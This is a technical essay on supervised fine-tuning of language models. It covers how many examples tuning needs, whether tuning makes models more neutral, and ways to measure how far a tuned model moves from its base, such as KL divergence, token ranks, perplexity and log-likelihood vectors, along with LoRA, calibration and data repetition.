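Even on serious questions, a base model may already be able to produce both sides of the argument. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, gave Llama 2 7B and its chat version 434 controversial yes-or-no questions and sampled five responses to each. The base model mostly answered yes or no, in 37 words on average. The chat model usually gave both sides, in 412 words. Lake and colleagues conclude that a single chat response tends to combine useful points spread across several base model responses, and that the content it leaves out is mostly irrelevant or unhelpful.

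They also tried to get the same behavior by prompting the base model instead of tuning it. URIAL's three examples raised the base model's average response length to 203 words and made its stance more consistent across samples. When they added better-chosen examples and hints about the content, the base model's responses resembled the chat model's about as closely as the chat model's resembled each other. The hints came from the chat model's own responses, so this isn't a fair comparison of prompting and tuning, but it supports their argument that the base model could already produce such answers.

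Response length makes it harder to separate format from content. A 37-word response often has room for only one side of an issue, while a 400-word response has room for several. If the LLaMA models' responses grew longer after the first 8,000 examples, ObjecQA could have risen partly for that reason, and IFS would not have reflected the change. Testing responses of a fixed length would help separate the two effects.

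Newer models also become more neutral after tuning. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) tests political stances with posts by politicians. The share of neutral answers rose from 3.1% in the base version of Gemma 3 12B to 22.1% in the tuned version, from 0% to 11.4% for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 5.1% to 16.2% for Qwen2.5 14B. The study suggests that developers may have aimed for neutrality. Because the tuned versions are finished assistants, the figures can't show how much of the change came from SFT or from the number of SFT examples.

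### Eight thousand of what?

LIMA needed 1,000 examples and the two LLaMA models needed about 8,000, but the two results nearly match if every presentation of an example is counted. LIMA was trained on its examples several times, for 5,000 to 10,000 presentations in all. The 8,000 examples came from a much larger dataset, so the LLaMA models were presumably trained on each of them once.

The match at about 8,000 presentations may well be a coincidence, so it is weak evidence that a model needs that many to learn the format, whether or not the examples repeat. Zhou and colleagues chose LIMA's checkpoint for the quality of its responses, and the model may have stopped continuing prompts much earlier. In the mathematics result from Raghavendra and colleagues, the model learned its format in only about 300 presentations.

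| Result | Distinct examples | Presentations | Update steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, format errors in mathematics level off | 100 | 300 | about 150 |
| LIMA, range for the chosen checkpoint | 1,000 | 5,000–10,000 | 160–310 |
| LLaMA 7B and 13B, IFS levels off | about 8,000 | about 8,000 | not reported |
| Llama 3 3B on WildChat, neutrality nears its peak | about 69,000 | about 69,000 | about 540 |

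Update steps might be a better unit than presentations for measuring how much training a model needs to learn the format. The first two results are close in steps but far apart in presentations. AlShikh and colleagues don't report their batch size, learning rate or number of epochs, so we can't tell whether the third result agrees. Its 8,000 presentations would take 250 steps in batches of 32, which is close to the first two results, but only 63 in batches of 128.

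As in the study by Raghavendra and colleagues, training on more examples also meant more updates to the weights, and either could have raised the ObjecQA score. To separate the two effects, someone would have to train one model on 8,000 examples repeated many times and another on 410,000 different ones, with the same number of updates, and test both on the same questions.

*Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) later made a similar comparison for reasoning, training Olmo3 7B and Qwen3 8B on long worked solutions while holding the number of updates constant. Fewer examples over more epochs consistently gave better results than more examples over fewer epochs on two years of the AIME math competition and on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

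*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found the reverse on narrower tasks, where new examples lowered the loss and extra passes did not. Extra passes could also do harm. Qwen3 8B scored 0.78 on IFEval before it was tuned on a support task, 0.73 after two epochs of tuning, and 0.34 after eight. Repeating examples and adding new ones have different effects, and which is better depends on the task. A warning about "more instructions" should therefore specify whether it means more distinct examples or more training on the same ones.

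### How the result became a general warning

Within months, Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2023) cited the experiment in their survey, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human*, in a paragraph on the best number of instructions. They write that LLaMA needs about 8,000 to reach a high IFS, and add, "More instructions could potentially induce a semantic shift in the foundational LLMs."

The survey's wording is cautious and close to the original abstract, which also refers to changes in the base model's "semantics". But the abstract limits the finding to "this particular case" and names objectivity as its example. The survey's paragraph leaves out ObjecQA, the single dataset and the questions about cats and dogs. A reader who knows only the survey could easily conclude that the model generally loses what it learned in pretraining, and that this loss begins at 8,000. AlShikh and colleagues didn't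 test for such a loss. Bhatia and colleagues did run standard benchmarks such as MMLU on their tuned models, and saw no degradation even though the models' stances had changed.

In the next sentence of their survey, Wang, Zhong and colleagues credit Zhou and colleagues with showing that 6,000 high-quality instructions are enough, but LIMA's training set had 1,000.

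## How can the distance from the base model be measured?

Researchers measure how far tuning has moved a model from its pretraining by comparing the probabilities that the tuned and base models give to the same text, or by comparing the two models' weights and internal activity. These measures often disagree, and most of them don't separate changes in a model's opinions from changes in how it phrases them.

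### KL divergence

Suppose someone asks a base model and its tuned version whether cats or dogs make better pets, and only three answers are possible.

| Answer | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| "Cats" | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| "Dogs" | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| "It depends" | 0.2 | 0.8 |

If $p$ is the base model's distribution and $q$ the tuned model's, the KL divergence of the tuned model from the base is

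$$D(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_y q(y)\,\ln\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

Here that is 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.3) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.2), or about 0.84 nats. A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms, and equals about 1.44 bits. In data compression, if someone stores the tuned model's answers using a code designed for the base model, each answer takes about 0.84 nats more on average than it would with a code designed for the tuned model.

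Swapping the two models gives the divergence of the base from the tuned model, $D(p \,\|\, q)$, which is 0.86 nats. The two directions give similar values in this example, but they can differ widely. If the tuned model almost never produced "cats", with probabilities of 0.001, 0.199 and 0.8, the divergence of tuned from base would be 1.02 nats and the divergence of base from tuned would be 2.95. If it gave "cats" a probability of zero, the divergence of base from tuned would be infinite, while the divergence of tuned from base would still be about 1.03.

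$D(q \,\|\, p)$ averages over the tuned model's answers, so it is good at detecting new behavior, but an answer the tuned model no longer gives hardly counts. The reverse, $D(p \,\|\, q)$, averages over the base model's answers and is better at detecting what the tuned model has stopped saying, which is closer to what people mean when they worry that tuning erases something.

Some researchers avoid choosing a direction by using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, as *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) does in a study of reasoning models. This measure compares each model with the average of the two and takes the mean of the results, so it is the same in both directions. It can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats. For the pet question it is 0.20, and it would rise only to 0.27 if the tuned model never said "cats".

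Researchers estimate the KL divergence between two models by sampling responses from one of them and averaging the difference between the log-probabilities that the two models give those responses, because there are too many possible responses of several hundred tokens to sum over them all. They can also compute the divergence at each token and add up the results. A published figure may therefore be per token or per response. For a 500-token response, the per-response figure is 500 times the average per-token figure.

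### The choice of prompts

The pet example has one prompt, but in practice researchers average the divergence over a set of prompts, and the choice of set can matter as much as the formula. If one prompt in a hundred is about pets and the model's answers to the other 99 haven't changed, the average falls from 0.84 nats to 0.0084, even though the answers about pets have changed just as much.

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics problems, either by SFT on a stronger model's solutions or by reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers. On prompts from the MATH benchmark, the KL divergence from the base model was 0.372 for one of the SFT models and 0.084 for the reinforcement learning model. On IFEval's instructions, which have little to do with mathematics, it was 0.283 and 0.019 respectively.

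The SFT model had therefore moved about 4 times as far as the other model on mathematics and about 15 times as far on IFEval. A team that measured only on prompts like its training data would have missed most of this difference. No neutral set of prompts exists for measuring how far a model has moved overall, so anyone reporting a distance from pretraining should state which prompts it covers.

### What a small divergence guarantees

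KL divergence would be of limited interest if it put no limit on how much a model's behavior could change. It does put one on any score between 0 and 1, such as the share of correct answers. If $f$ is the score of a response, then

$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}[f(y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}[f(y)]\,\right| \;\leq\; \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,D(q \,\|\, p)}$$

The average score can't change by more than the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. For the pet question, this is half of 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.6, or 0.6. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence, which is 0.65 here. A score that gives 1 to "it depends" and 0 to anything else rises from 0.2 to 0.8, a change of 0.6, which is close to that limit. Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TMS*, state a version for fine-tuned models with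 a limit twice as high.

If the divergence over a whole response is 0.02 nats, the bound is the square root of 0.01, so such a score can change by at most 10 percentage points on average. A divergence of 0.01 nats per token is larger, because it adds up to 5 nats over 500 tokens. The bound is then 1.58, which is uninformative because a score between 0 and 1 can never change by more than 1. Huan and colleagues' figures appear to be averages per token. If so, even their smallest, 0.019, gives a bound above 1 for responses longer than about 105 tokens.

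The bound also applies only to the average over the measured prompts. In the set with one pet question in a hundred, a 60-point change in the answers about pets would change the average score by only 0.6 points, and the bound would allow a change of 6.5 points. Neither figure would reveal how much the pet answers had changed. A large divergence also doesn't show that any score has changed, because the model may just be wording the same answers differently.

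### Was the token already the base model's first choice?

Lin and colleagues, who developed URIAL, tested the superficial alignment hypothesis with a simpler comparison. They had the tuned model write a response, always picking its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the question and the response so far, and checked where it ranked the tuned model's next token. They called the position *unshifted* if the token ranked first, *marginal* if it ranked second or third, and *shifted* if it ranked lower.

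When Llama 2 7B Chat answered 1,000 questions, 77.7% of the tokens were the base model's first choice, and 92.2% were in its top three. The percentages were similar for Vicuna 7B and Mistral 7B Instruct, which were trained with SFT but not reinforcement learning. Many of the shifted tokens were words like "Thank", "Here" and "However", or the beginnings of refusals, such as "cannot" and "sorry". Most words that carried facts were unshifted. Once a response had begun with "Thank you for asking! The", the base model could give the answer itself.

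This is good evidence that the base model already had the facts, but weaker evidence that tuning changes only style. At every position, the base model continues text that the tuned model wrote, so one early choice can determine the content of everything after it. If the tuned model opens with "It depends" where the base model would have chosen cats, the next 100 tokens may all be unshifted, and the two models will appear to agree 99% of the time. Lin and colleagues did find that KL divergence fell as responses went on. Refusing a request also changes the content of the answer, even if the refusal begins with an ordinary word like "sorry".

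Ranks also leave out how much the probabilities changed. If we treat each answer to the pet question as one token, the probability of "it depends" rises from 0.2 to 0.8, but the position counts as marginal because "it depends" was already the base model's third choice. A tiny change in probability can also reverse the order of two nearly tied tokens. *Nudging* (2024) reports that base and tuned models disagree more often where the base model is uncertain, so some of the disagreements are probably reversals of near-ties.

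The percentages reveal little about the kind of change, as a comparison with further pretraining shows. Developers continue a model's pretraining on specialized text mainly to add knowledge. *ADEPT* (2025) applied the method of Lin and colleagues to such models on MMLU questions. For full pretraining on new data, 75.6% of tokens were unshifted and 5.6% were shifted in one case, and 85.5% and 4.4% in another. These percentages are similar to those for chat tuning, which supposedly adds almost no knowledge.

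Newer work on reasoning models supports the same point more strongly. The Qwen Pilot Team compared Qwen2.5-32B with SimpleRL and DAPO, two versions of it trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics. On AIME 2024 competition problems, the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the base model was close to zero at more than 98% of positions for SimpleRL and more than 83% for DAPO. Where the models differed, the trained version's most likely token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time.

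This training would count as superficial by the reasoning of 2023. But the researchers then had one model write a solution and let the other choose the token wherever the divergence was above a threshold.

| Model that wrote the solution | Model that chose some tokens | Tokens changed per solution | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% → over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base | 29 (5%) | 25.5% → under 8.3% |
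| Base | DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% → over 44% |
| DAPO | Base | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% → under 8.5% |

A few percent of the tokens accounted for the whole improvement, and many of the swapped tokens would look interchangeable to a human reader. So the number of shifted tokens is a poor measure of how much they matter. The results don't apply directly to instruction tuning, because SFT of the same base model changed many more positions than reinforcement learning did.

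The pattern within a response differs too. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* compared a reasoning model of 32 billion weights with ordinary models of 1.5 billion. The share of tokens on which they disagreed fell to about 20% early in the response, then rose to about 30% and stayed there. Most of the disagreement came at the start of sentences, with words like "wait" and "perhaps". The difference in size could have caused some of the disagreement but is unlikely to be the main cause, because a 1.5-billion-weight reasoning model disagreed with the large one much less.

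### Perplexity on held-out text

Perplexity is easier to compute because it needs only a set of texts and the probabilities that one model gives them. Its connection to KL divergence depends on where the texts come from. If they are samples from the base model, the rise in average loss from the base to the tuned model estimates $D(p \,\|\, q)$. Ordinary web text can serve as a rough substitute, because the base model learned to imitate it. But researchers often use held-out instruction data, and then perplexity measures how well the model predicts one set of answers.

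Perplexity on held-out text can be a misleading guide to the quality of a model's own answers. Zhou and colleagues measured LIMA's perplexity on 2,000 held-out Stack Exchange examples during training. It rose with more training steps, which is usually a sign of overfitting, but ChatGPT's ratings of the model's responses also rose.

The two results are compatible because perplexity depends on the probability the model gives to an answer someone else wrote, while the ratings are for answers the model writes itself. If the reference answer to the pet question is "cats", its surprisal rises from 1 bit in the base model to 3.3 bits in the tuned one, even if most people would prefer to read "it depends". Any model that becomes more confident in one good wording has to give less probability to the others.

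ChatGPT rated the answers on a scale that gave higher scores for good layout, so LIMA's improvement may have been partly cosmetic. Khan and colleagues saw the same pattern with answers that a program could check. They tuned Qwen2.5 1.5B on mathematics problems, and the loss on held-out solutions fell from 1.88 to 0.44 in the first 1,000 steps. Between steps 1,000 and 5,000, the loss rose to 0.98, but accuracy also rose, from 56.5% to 62.4%.

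An average over texts can also hide changes that cancel out. If tuning makes code more probable and poetry less probable by the same amount, perplexity on a mixture of the two stays the same.

### Log-likelihood vectors

Keeping a separate number for each text avoids this cancellation. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) represents each model by the log-probabilities it gives to the same 10,000 excerpts, which average 972 bytes and come from a large public collection called the Pile. These 10,000 numbers are the model's log-likelihood vector. After subtracting each model's average from its numbers, the researchers can treat the vectors as points in space and measure the distances between them.

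These distances have a direct relation to KL divergence. When two models are close to each other and to the distribution that the texts came from,

$$2\,D(q \,\|\, p) \;\approx\; \mathrm{Var}_x\big[\ln q(x) - \ln p(x)\big]$$

The right-hand side is the squared distance between the two centered vectors, divided by the number of texts. If tuning made every text less probable by the same factor, the variance would be zero. It becomes large when some texts gain probability relative to others.

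The formula is less accurate when the models are further apart. For the pet question, with the base model as the source of the texts, it gives a divergence of 0.65 nats, well short of the true 0.84 and 0.86. For a milder shift, to 0.45, 0.3 and 0.25, it gives 0.0077, and the true values are 0.0084 and 0.0081. The exact KL divergence is too hard to compute for real models, so the researchers compared the formula with another estimate on 287 of them and found a correlation of 0.90.

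The main advantage is that the method needs little compute. Each model makes one pass over the texts, which takes about ten minutes on a single graphics card for a model with 7 billion weights. It can then be compared with any other model, including those that divide text into tokens differently. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) used the method to work out what counts as a large distance. It divided the distances by the length of the text to express them in bits per byte.

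| Models compared | Median KL divergence (bits per byte) |
|---|---|
| Before and after fine-tuning (66 pairs) | 0.40 |
| Before and after 8-bit quantization | 0.44 |
| Before and after 4-bit quantization | 0.49 |
| Two random models of the same type | 0.95 |
| Two random models of any type | 2.2 |

Fine-tuning moved a typical model less than half the distance between two random models of its type. But 0.40 bits per byte is about 270 nats for an average excerpt, which is too large for the Pinsker bound to be useful. Quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory, moved models slightly further than fine-tuning did. People who quantize a model hope it will behave as before, so a distance of this size doesn't show that a model has learned anything.

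The direction in which a model moves may be more informative than the distance. Among eight Llama 2 models, 8-bit quantization moved the vectors in almost the same direction (an average cosine similarity of 0.98, where 1 means identical), so mostly the same texts gained and lost probability each time. Two models at equal distances from their bases may therefore have changed in recognizably different ways. All these results are for excerpts from the Pile, and Kishino and colleagues haven't tested other kinds of text, such as chat.

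### Weights and internal representations

Comparing the two models' weights can mislead, because different weights can produce identical behavior. For example, if two units in a layer swap places and their connections move with them, the output stays the same.

Kishino and colleagues found that the weights of the Pythia models kept drifting late in pretraining, after the models' predictions had largely settled. Between steps 120,000 and 130,000, the squared distance that the weights had moved grew almost in proportion to the number of steps. The squared distance between log-likelihood vectors, which reflects changes in the models' predictions, grew much more slowly, with an exponent of about 0.2 for most model sizes. At that rate, ten times as many steps multiply the squared distance by only 1.6.

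A small change in the weights can also have a large effect on what the model does, as Huan and colleagues point out. Weight distance is most useful for closely related models. In the work on log-likelihood vectors, researchers blended the weights of Llama 2 7B, its chat version and Vicuna in various proportions. The blends formed a grid in weight space, and their log-likelihood vectors formed a distorted but continuous version of that grid.

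Huan and colleagues instead compared *hidden states*, the lists of numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next. They ran the same prompts through the base and tuned models, reduced the hidden states to the two directions in which they varied most, and measured how far the average position had moved. They argue that this method reflects a model's internal knowledge more faithfully than its weights do, and can distinguish lost knowledge from changes that leave knowledge intact.

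Their own results give reason for doubt. The table shows the shift on prompts that need little reasoning, and the average score on four benchmarks that also need little reasoning.

| Model | Shift in hidden states | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 0 | 45.7% |
| SFT on solutions with long reasoning | 38.2 | 21.1% |
| SFT on solutions without it | 113.7 | 29.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 36.9 | 53.2% |

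The model trained on long reasoning moved about as far as the one trained with reinforcement learning, but its score fell by more than half while the other's rose. The model that moved three times as far did better than the one trained on long reasoning. An average position in two dimensions leaves out most of what is in the hidden states, so a small shift doesn't prove that a model has kept its abilities.

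### Content or format?

None of these measures separates content from format by itself. Suppose that tuning leaves the probabilities of "cats", "dogs" and "it depends" at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but raises the share of answers that open with "Great question!" from 1% to 90%. The KL divergence of the tuned model from the base model is then 3.82 nats, more than four times the 0.84 nats for a change in those three probabilities.

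KL divergence can be split, though. If we describe each response by its format $F$ and its content $C$, then

$$D(q \,\|\, p) = D(q_F \,\|\, p_F) + \mathbb{E}_{f \sim q_F}\big[D(q_{C \mid f} \,\|\, p_{C \mid f})\big]$$

The first term measures the change in format, and the second measures the change in content among responses with the same format. In the "Great question!" example, the first term is 3.82 and the second is zero. A simpler method is to add up the probabilities of all the responses that give the same answer, whatever their wording, and compute the divergence between the totals. The result is never larger than the divergence between the full texts.

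ObjecQA and *Value Drifts* both used a language model to group responses by content in this way, so any bias that model has toward a particular style can still let format affect the groupings. Researchers can also hold the format roughly constant by giving the base model a prompt like URIAL's before they compare its answers with the tuned model's. If the answers still differ, format is a less likely explanation.

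Log-likelihoods can partly measure this distance without a judge. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) compares the log-probability of a response given its prompt, $\ln p(y \mid x)$, with its log-probability without the prompt, $\ln p(y)$. The difference is the prompt's contribution. One model in the paper, Teleut 7B, is Qwen2.5 7B after training on the Tülu 3 data. Training raised the average log-probability of Tülu 3's responses given their prompts by 43.3 nats, but the prompt's contribution grew by only 5.7 nats. The remaining 37.6 nats came from the responses becoming more probable even without the prompt.

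That fits well with Hewitt and colleagues' finding that a model can learn to follow instructions from responses alone. But $\ln p(y)$ doesn't measure only format, since a general preference for balanced opinions would raise it too. The figures also depend on which responses are scored. The same training lowered the average log-probability of responses from Infinity-Instruct, a different instruction collection, by 9.9 nats.

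Sorting responses by content is still the most direct way to show that a model's answers have changed, but someone has to choose the classes in advance. A test that sorts answers about pets into "cats", "dogs" and "it depends" won't detect that the model has started giving bad advice on feeding them.

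## Do more examples move the model further from its starting point?

Training on more examples sometimes moves a model further from its starting point, but the fine-tuning method and the kind of data often matter more. Most researchers who enlarged a dataset also trained for longer, so it is hard to tell how much of a shift came from the added examples.

### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues made one of the most direct comparisons in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (2024). They tuned three sizes of Llama 2, Mistral 7B and the much smaller Phi-1.5, sometimes with LoRA and sometimes by updating every weight. Their datasets were LIMA, Dolly, Alpaca, MedInstruct (52,000 medical examples) and the Tülu 2 mix (326,000 examples from many sources). They also trained on samples of the larger datasets, starting at 1,000 examples.

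Ghosh and colleagues had each tuned model answer 800 of the instructions that Lin and colleagues had used to test URIAL. They then repeated Lin and colleagues' token-by-token comparison with the base model, recording the KL divergence and the rank and probability that the base model gave each token.

LoRA shifted the models only slightly, and enlarging the dataset had a negligible effect on the shift. Full fine-tuning shifted them much more. Larger models moved less than smaller ones under both methods. With LoRA, the divergence was high in the first 5% of each sentence and then dropped sharply, so the model had mostly learned new ways to begin sentences. Full fine-tuning spread the divergence more evenly across each sentence.

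Ghosh and colleagues plotted the shifts as curves without giving exact values, and they don't state in the text whether the shift under full fine-tuning grew with the dataset. They do report response quality at each dataset size. The table shows GPT-4 Turbo's ratings, from 1 to 5, of the factual accuracy of responses from Llama 2 7B tuned on samples of the Tülu 2 mix.

| Examples | Update steps (approximate) | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
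|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 94 | 3.48 | 2.13 |
| 10,000 | 940 | 3.54 | 2.48 |
| 25,000 | 2,300 | 3.62 | 2.47 |
| 50,000 | 4,700 | 3.67 | 2.45 |
| 150,000 | 14,000 | 3.66 | 2.59 |
| 326,000 | 31,000 | 3.72 | 3.35 |

With full fine-tuning, most of the improvement came between 150,000 and 326,000 examples. If the model also moved further from its base, that did not reduce its accuracy overall. On Alpaca, though, the full fine-tuning score fell from 2.46 with 1,000 examples to 2.07 with 52,000.

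The fully tuned models learned some content from their training data. When asked what causes the northern lights, a model tuned on Dolly described where to see them, as a response in its training data did. Four experts traced 87% of 1,000 false or unhelpful phrases from fully tuned models to training examples about similar concepts, compared with 13.9% of 500 phrases from LoRA models. Coincidental matches are easy to find in a large dataset, but they probably don't explain this difference, because they should have been about as common for the LoRA models.

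The gap between the two methods is probably exaggerated, because Ghosh and colleagues gave both the same *learning rate*, which sets how much each update changes the weights. LoRA usually tolerates a higher rate than full fine-tuning. Mistral's helpfulness scores suggest that the rate was too high for full fine-tuning, since they were far lower than ordinary instruction tuning would produce. After full fine-tuning on Alpaca, Mistral scored between 1.01 and 1.13 at every dataset size, on a scale where 1 is the minimum, compared with 4.24 to 4.30 with LoRA.

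The finding that dataset size hardly matters under LoRA is better supported. Every run lasted three epochs, so training on the largest dataset also took 326 times as many update steps as training on the smallest. Since the shift barely changed, neither the extra examples nor the extra steps can have had much effect, unless they cancelled each other out. The result may still depend on the learning rate and on the low rank of the added matrices, which was 8.

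### A thousand tuned models

In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) found little difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning when they chose training settings separately for each. They trained 1,070 models from 12 base models of about 7 billion weights, four each for English, Chinese and Japanese. The ten training datasets, all in English, covered general requests, programming, mathematics and older benchmark tasks from FLAN. Most runs used 1,000 random examples from one dataset. They tested the models on 12 benchmarks and reported results mainly for ten of the base models, because the evaluation conditions for the other two were inconsistent.

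Harada and colleagues trained OLMo 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and LLM-jp-3 7B on either 1,000 or 20,000 examples. They kept the learning rate constant in this experiment, whereas in their other runs it followed a cosine curve. The larger datasets did not consistently improve accuracy. Raghavendra and colleagues had found steady gains over a similar range of dataset sizes, but they tested each model on the task it was trained on. Harada and colleagues tested every model on a dozen benchmarks, where a gain in mathematics alone can easily go unnoticed.

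They also mapped 757 of the tuned models. For each model, they computed a vector of 1,950 log-likelihoods, using 150 questions from each of 13 evaluation tasks. They then used t-SNE to arrange the vectors in two dimensions.

On the map, models with the same base formed tight groups, whatever data they had trained on. Models trained on 20,000 examples were more often near the map's outer edge, while those trained on 1,000 were closer to the middle. Harada and colleagues conclude that a larger dataset can sometimes move a model away from the best region. They also plotted checkpoints from the first ten epochs for three base models, and the checkpoints moved toward a shared region. Repeating examples therefore seems to have had a different effect from adding new ones.

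### Why the edge of the map isn't a distance

A t-SNE map is good at showing which models are close neighbors, but it says little about how far apart the others are. The method first converts the distances $d_{ij}$ between the original vectors into the probability that model $i$ would pick model $j$ as a neighbor:

$$p_{j \mid i} = \frac{\exp(-d_{ij}^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(-d_{ik}^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}$$

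It then arranges points on a page so that their neighbor probabilities match these as closely as possible. Suppose $\sigma_i$ is 1. A model at distance 1 contributes 0.61 to the sum, one at distance 5 contributes about 0.000004, and one at distance 10 contributes practically nothing. The last two are both effectively not neighbors, so drawing one twice as far away as the other barely improves the match. The method also chooses $\sigma_i$ separately for each model to give every model about the same effective number of neighbors, so a tight group and a loose one can look equally spread out.

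The 757 models on the map are all fine-tuned, so the middle isn't where the base models are, and a position near the edge doesn't show that a model is far from its base. The map probably also mixes learning-rate schedules, because the models trained on 20,000 examples had a constant rate and most of the others did not.

The original vectors could answer the question better. Someone could compute each tuned model's distance from its own base in all 1,950 dimensions, then compare the average for models tuned on 1,000 examples with the average for those tuned on 20,000.

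Another result suggests that a larger change can be a good sign. Models whose weights changed more about 60% of the way through the network also tended to gain more accuracy. The weights changed most in the upper layers, where this correlation was weaker.

### Which datasets helped

Low perplexity was the best predictor of improvement that Harada and colleagues found. A dataset generally helped more if the base model already gave its text a high probability, and this mattered more than whether the data resembled the test in meaning. Example length correlated only modestly with improvement.

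Such data should change a model less, because training pushes up a token's score in proportion to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token. The push is nine times as large for a token with a probability of 0.1 as for one with a probability of 0.9, so two datasets of the same size can push a model by very different amounts. However, Harada and colleagues correlated perplexity with benchmark scores, not with how far the model moved, and their ten datasets differ in too many other ways to show that perplexity caused the differences in scores.

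LIMA's data did no better than Alpaca's when both had 1,000 examples. Alpaca and UltraChat, a collection of synthetic conversations, improved scores fairly consistently, while LIMA brought no substantial gain by comparison. This casts doubt on the idea that careful curation made LIMA's data effective, especially since its responses are about ten times as long as Alpaca's. But only two of the 12 benchmarks grade open-ended responses to instructions. The others test things like mathematics, code and factual knowledge, which LIMA's developers never claimed their examples would improve.

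### Confidence can shift while accuracy stays the same

Instruction tuning can change how confident a model is in its answers even if it gets the same number right. A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.8 are correct. To measure the mismatch, researchers sort $N$ answers into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by confidence and compute the expected calibration error:

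$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{accuracy}(B_m) - \mathrm{confidence}(B_m)\big|$$

Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and gets 70 right, then gives 100 more with 60% confidence and gets 60 right. Its error is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0, or 0.1.

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, tuned LLaMA 7B for three epochs on equal-sized samples of Alpaca and OpenAssistant. They tested whether it could predict the next token of ordinary text, the first token of a name in a Wikipedia passage, and the answers to MMLU questions. In almost every run, calibration (how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy) got worse with more training. Accuracy generally stayed stable, so accuracy tests alone would have missed this shift.

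The second and third epochs repeated the same examples, so the damage came from more training, not more data. Training on Alpaca did the most harm. After one epoch on OpenAssistant, calibration on MMLU was better than the base model's, though it worsened in later epochs.

Zhu and colleagues presume that diversity explains the difference. Alpaca was generated from 175 seed tasks, and many of its examples are alike, while thousands of volunteers contributed to OpenAssistant. That is plausible, but the source of the responses could also matter, because people wrote OpenAssistant's and an OpenAI model wrote Alpaca's. Zhu and colleagues also expect a larger and more varied instruction dataset to improve calibration, as longer pretraining does, but they didn't test this.

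Zhu and colleagues found that extra epochs of LoRA training often raised calibration error by only about 0.001. The shared learning rate that weakens Ghosh and colleagues' comparison can't explain this result, because Zhu and colleagues used earlier projects' settings for each method. So LoRA probably limits some kinds of shift. However, *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* reports that training a small adapter reduced the model's ability to follow IFEval's instructions as much as full fine-tuning did.

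### What else changes when a dataset grows

The number of update steps $S$ depends on the number of distinct examples $N$, the number of epochs $E$ and the batch size $B$:

$$S = \frac{N E}{B}$$

Training on $N$ examples for $E$ epochs presents examples to the model $NE$ times in total. If the batch size is fixed, a researcher who adds examples must either train for more steps with the same number of epochs, or keep the same number of steps and repeat each example fewer times.

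Most studies let the number of training steps grow with the number of examples, and the result that format scores level off at about 8,000 examples has this problem too. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) did the same in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, but they measured KL divergence directly. They tuned Llama 2 and Llama 3 models on short factual questions about places, for one epoch in batches of 8, so training on 60, 240 and 1,920 examples took about 8, 30 and 240 steps. They measured the divergence at the first token of the answer, counting only the tuned model's ten most probable tokens.

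For Llama 3 8B, the divergence fell as the number of examples grew from 60 to 240, then rose. The researchers attribute the early fall to more stable training. The prompt format may also have contributed, because the base model seems to have received each fact as a sentence to complete, while the tuned models received a question. A model tuned on 60 examples may not yet have learned to start its response with the answer.

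The later rise was steepest for models trained on facts that the base model rarely or never got right. All the models trained on 1,920 examples took the same number of training steps, so this difference must have come from the choice of facts. In one comparison, raising the number of examples from 240 to 1,920 lowered average accuracy from 55.3% to 45.0% when the base model had never produced the training facts correctly. When it already knew them well, accuracy rose slightly, from 54.0% to 55.2%.

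*Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* instead kept the number of steps the same. With 51,200 steps and one example per step, Olmo3 7B averaged 17.2% on the reasoning tests after one epoch on 51,200 examples, and 38.8% after 32 epochs on 1,600. Much of the gain came from learning to finish solutions within the length limit. Models finished 24% of them after one epoch of training and about 89% after 32.

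To measure forgetting, the researchers compared many epochs on 200 examples with one epoch on larger datasets, keeping the amount of training fixed. Both lowered the MMLU score, but the larger datasets lowered it slightly more. A measure based on the model's probabilities might rank the two differently, because repetition also made the model more confident and substantially raised its loss on held-out solutions. A model's probabilities can change a great deal without changing its answers on a multiple-choice test like MMLU.

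The number of times fine-tuning data can be repeated before a model overfits varies widely. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports that the data could be repeated up to 64 times before models overfitted, in every subject tested. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, overfitting began after two epochs.

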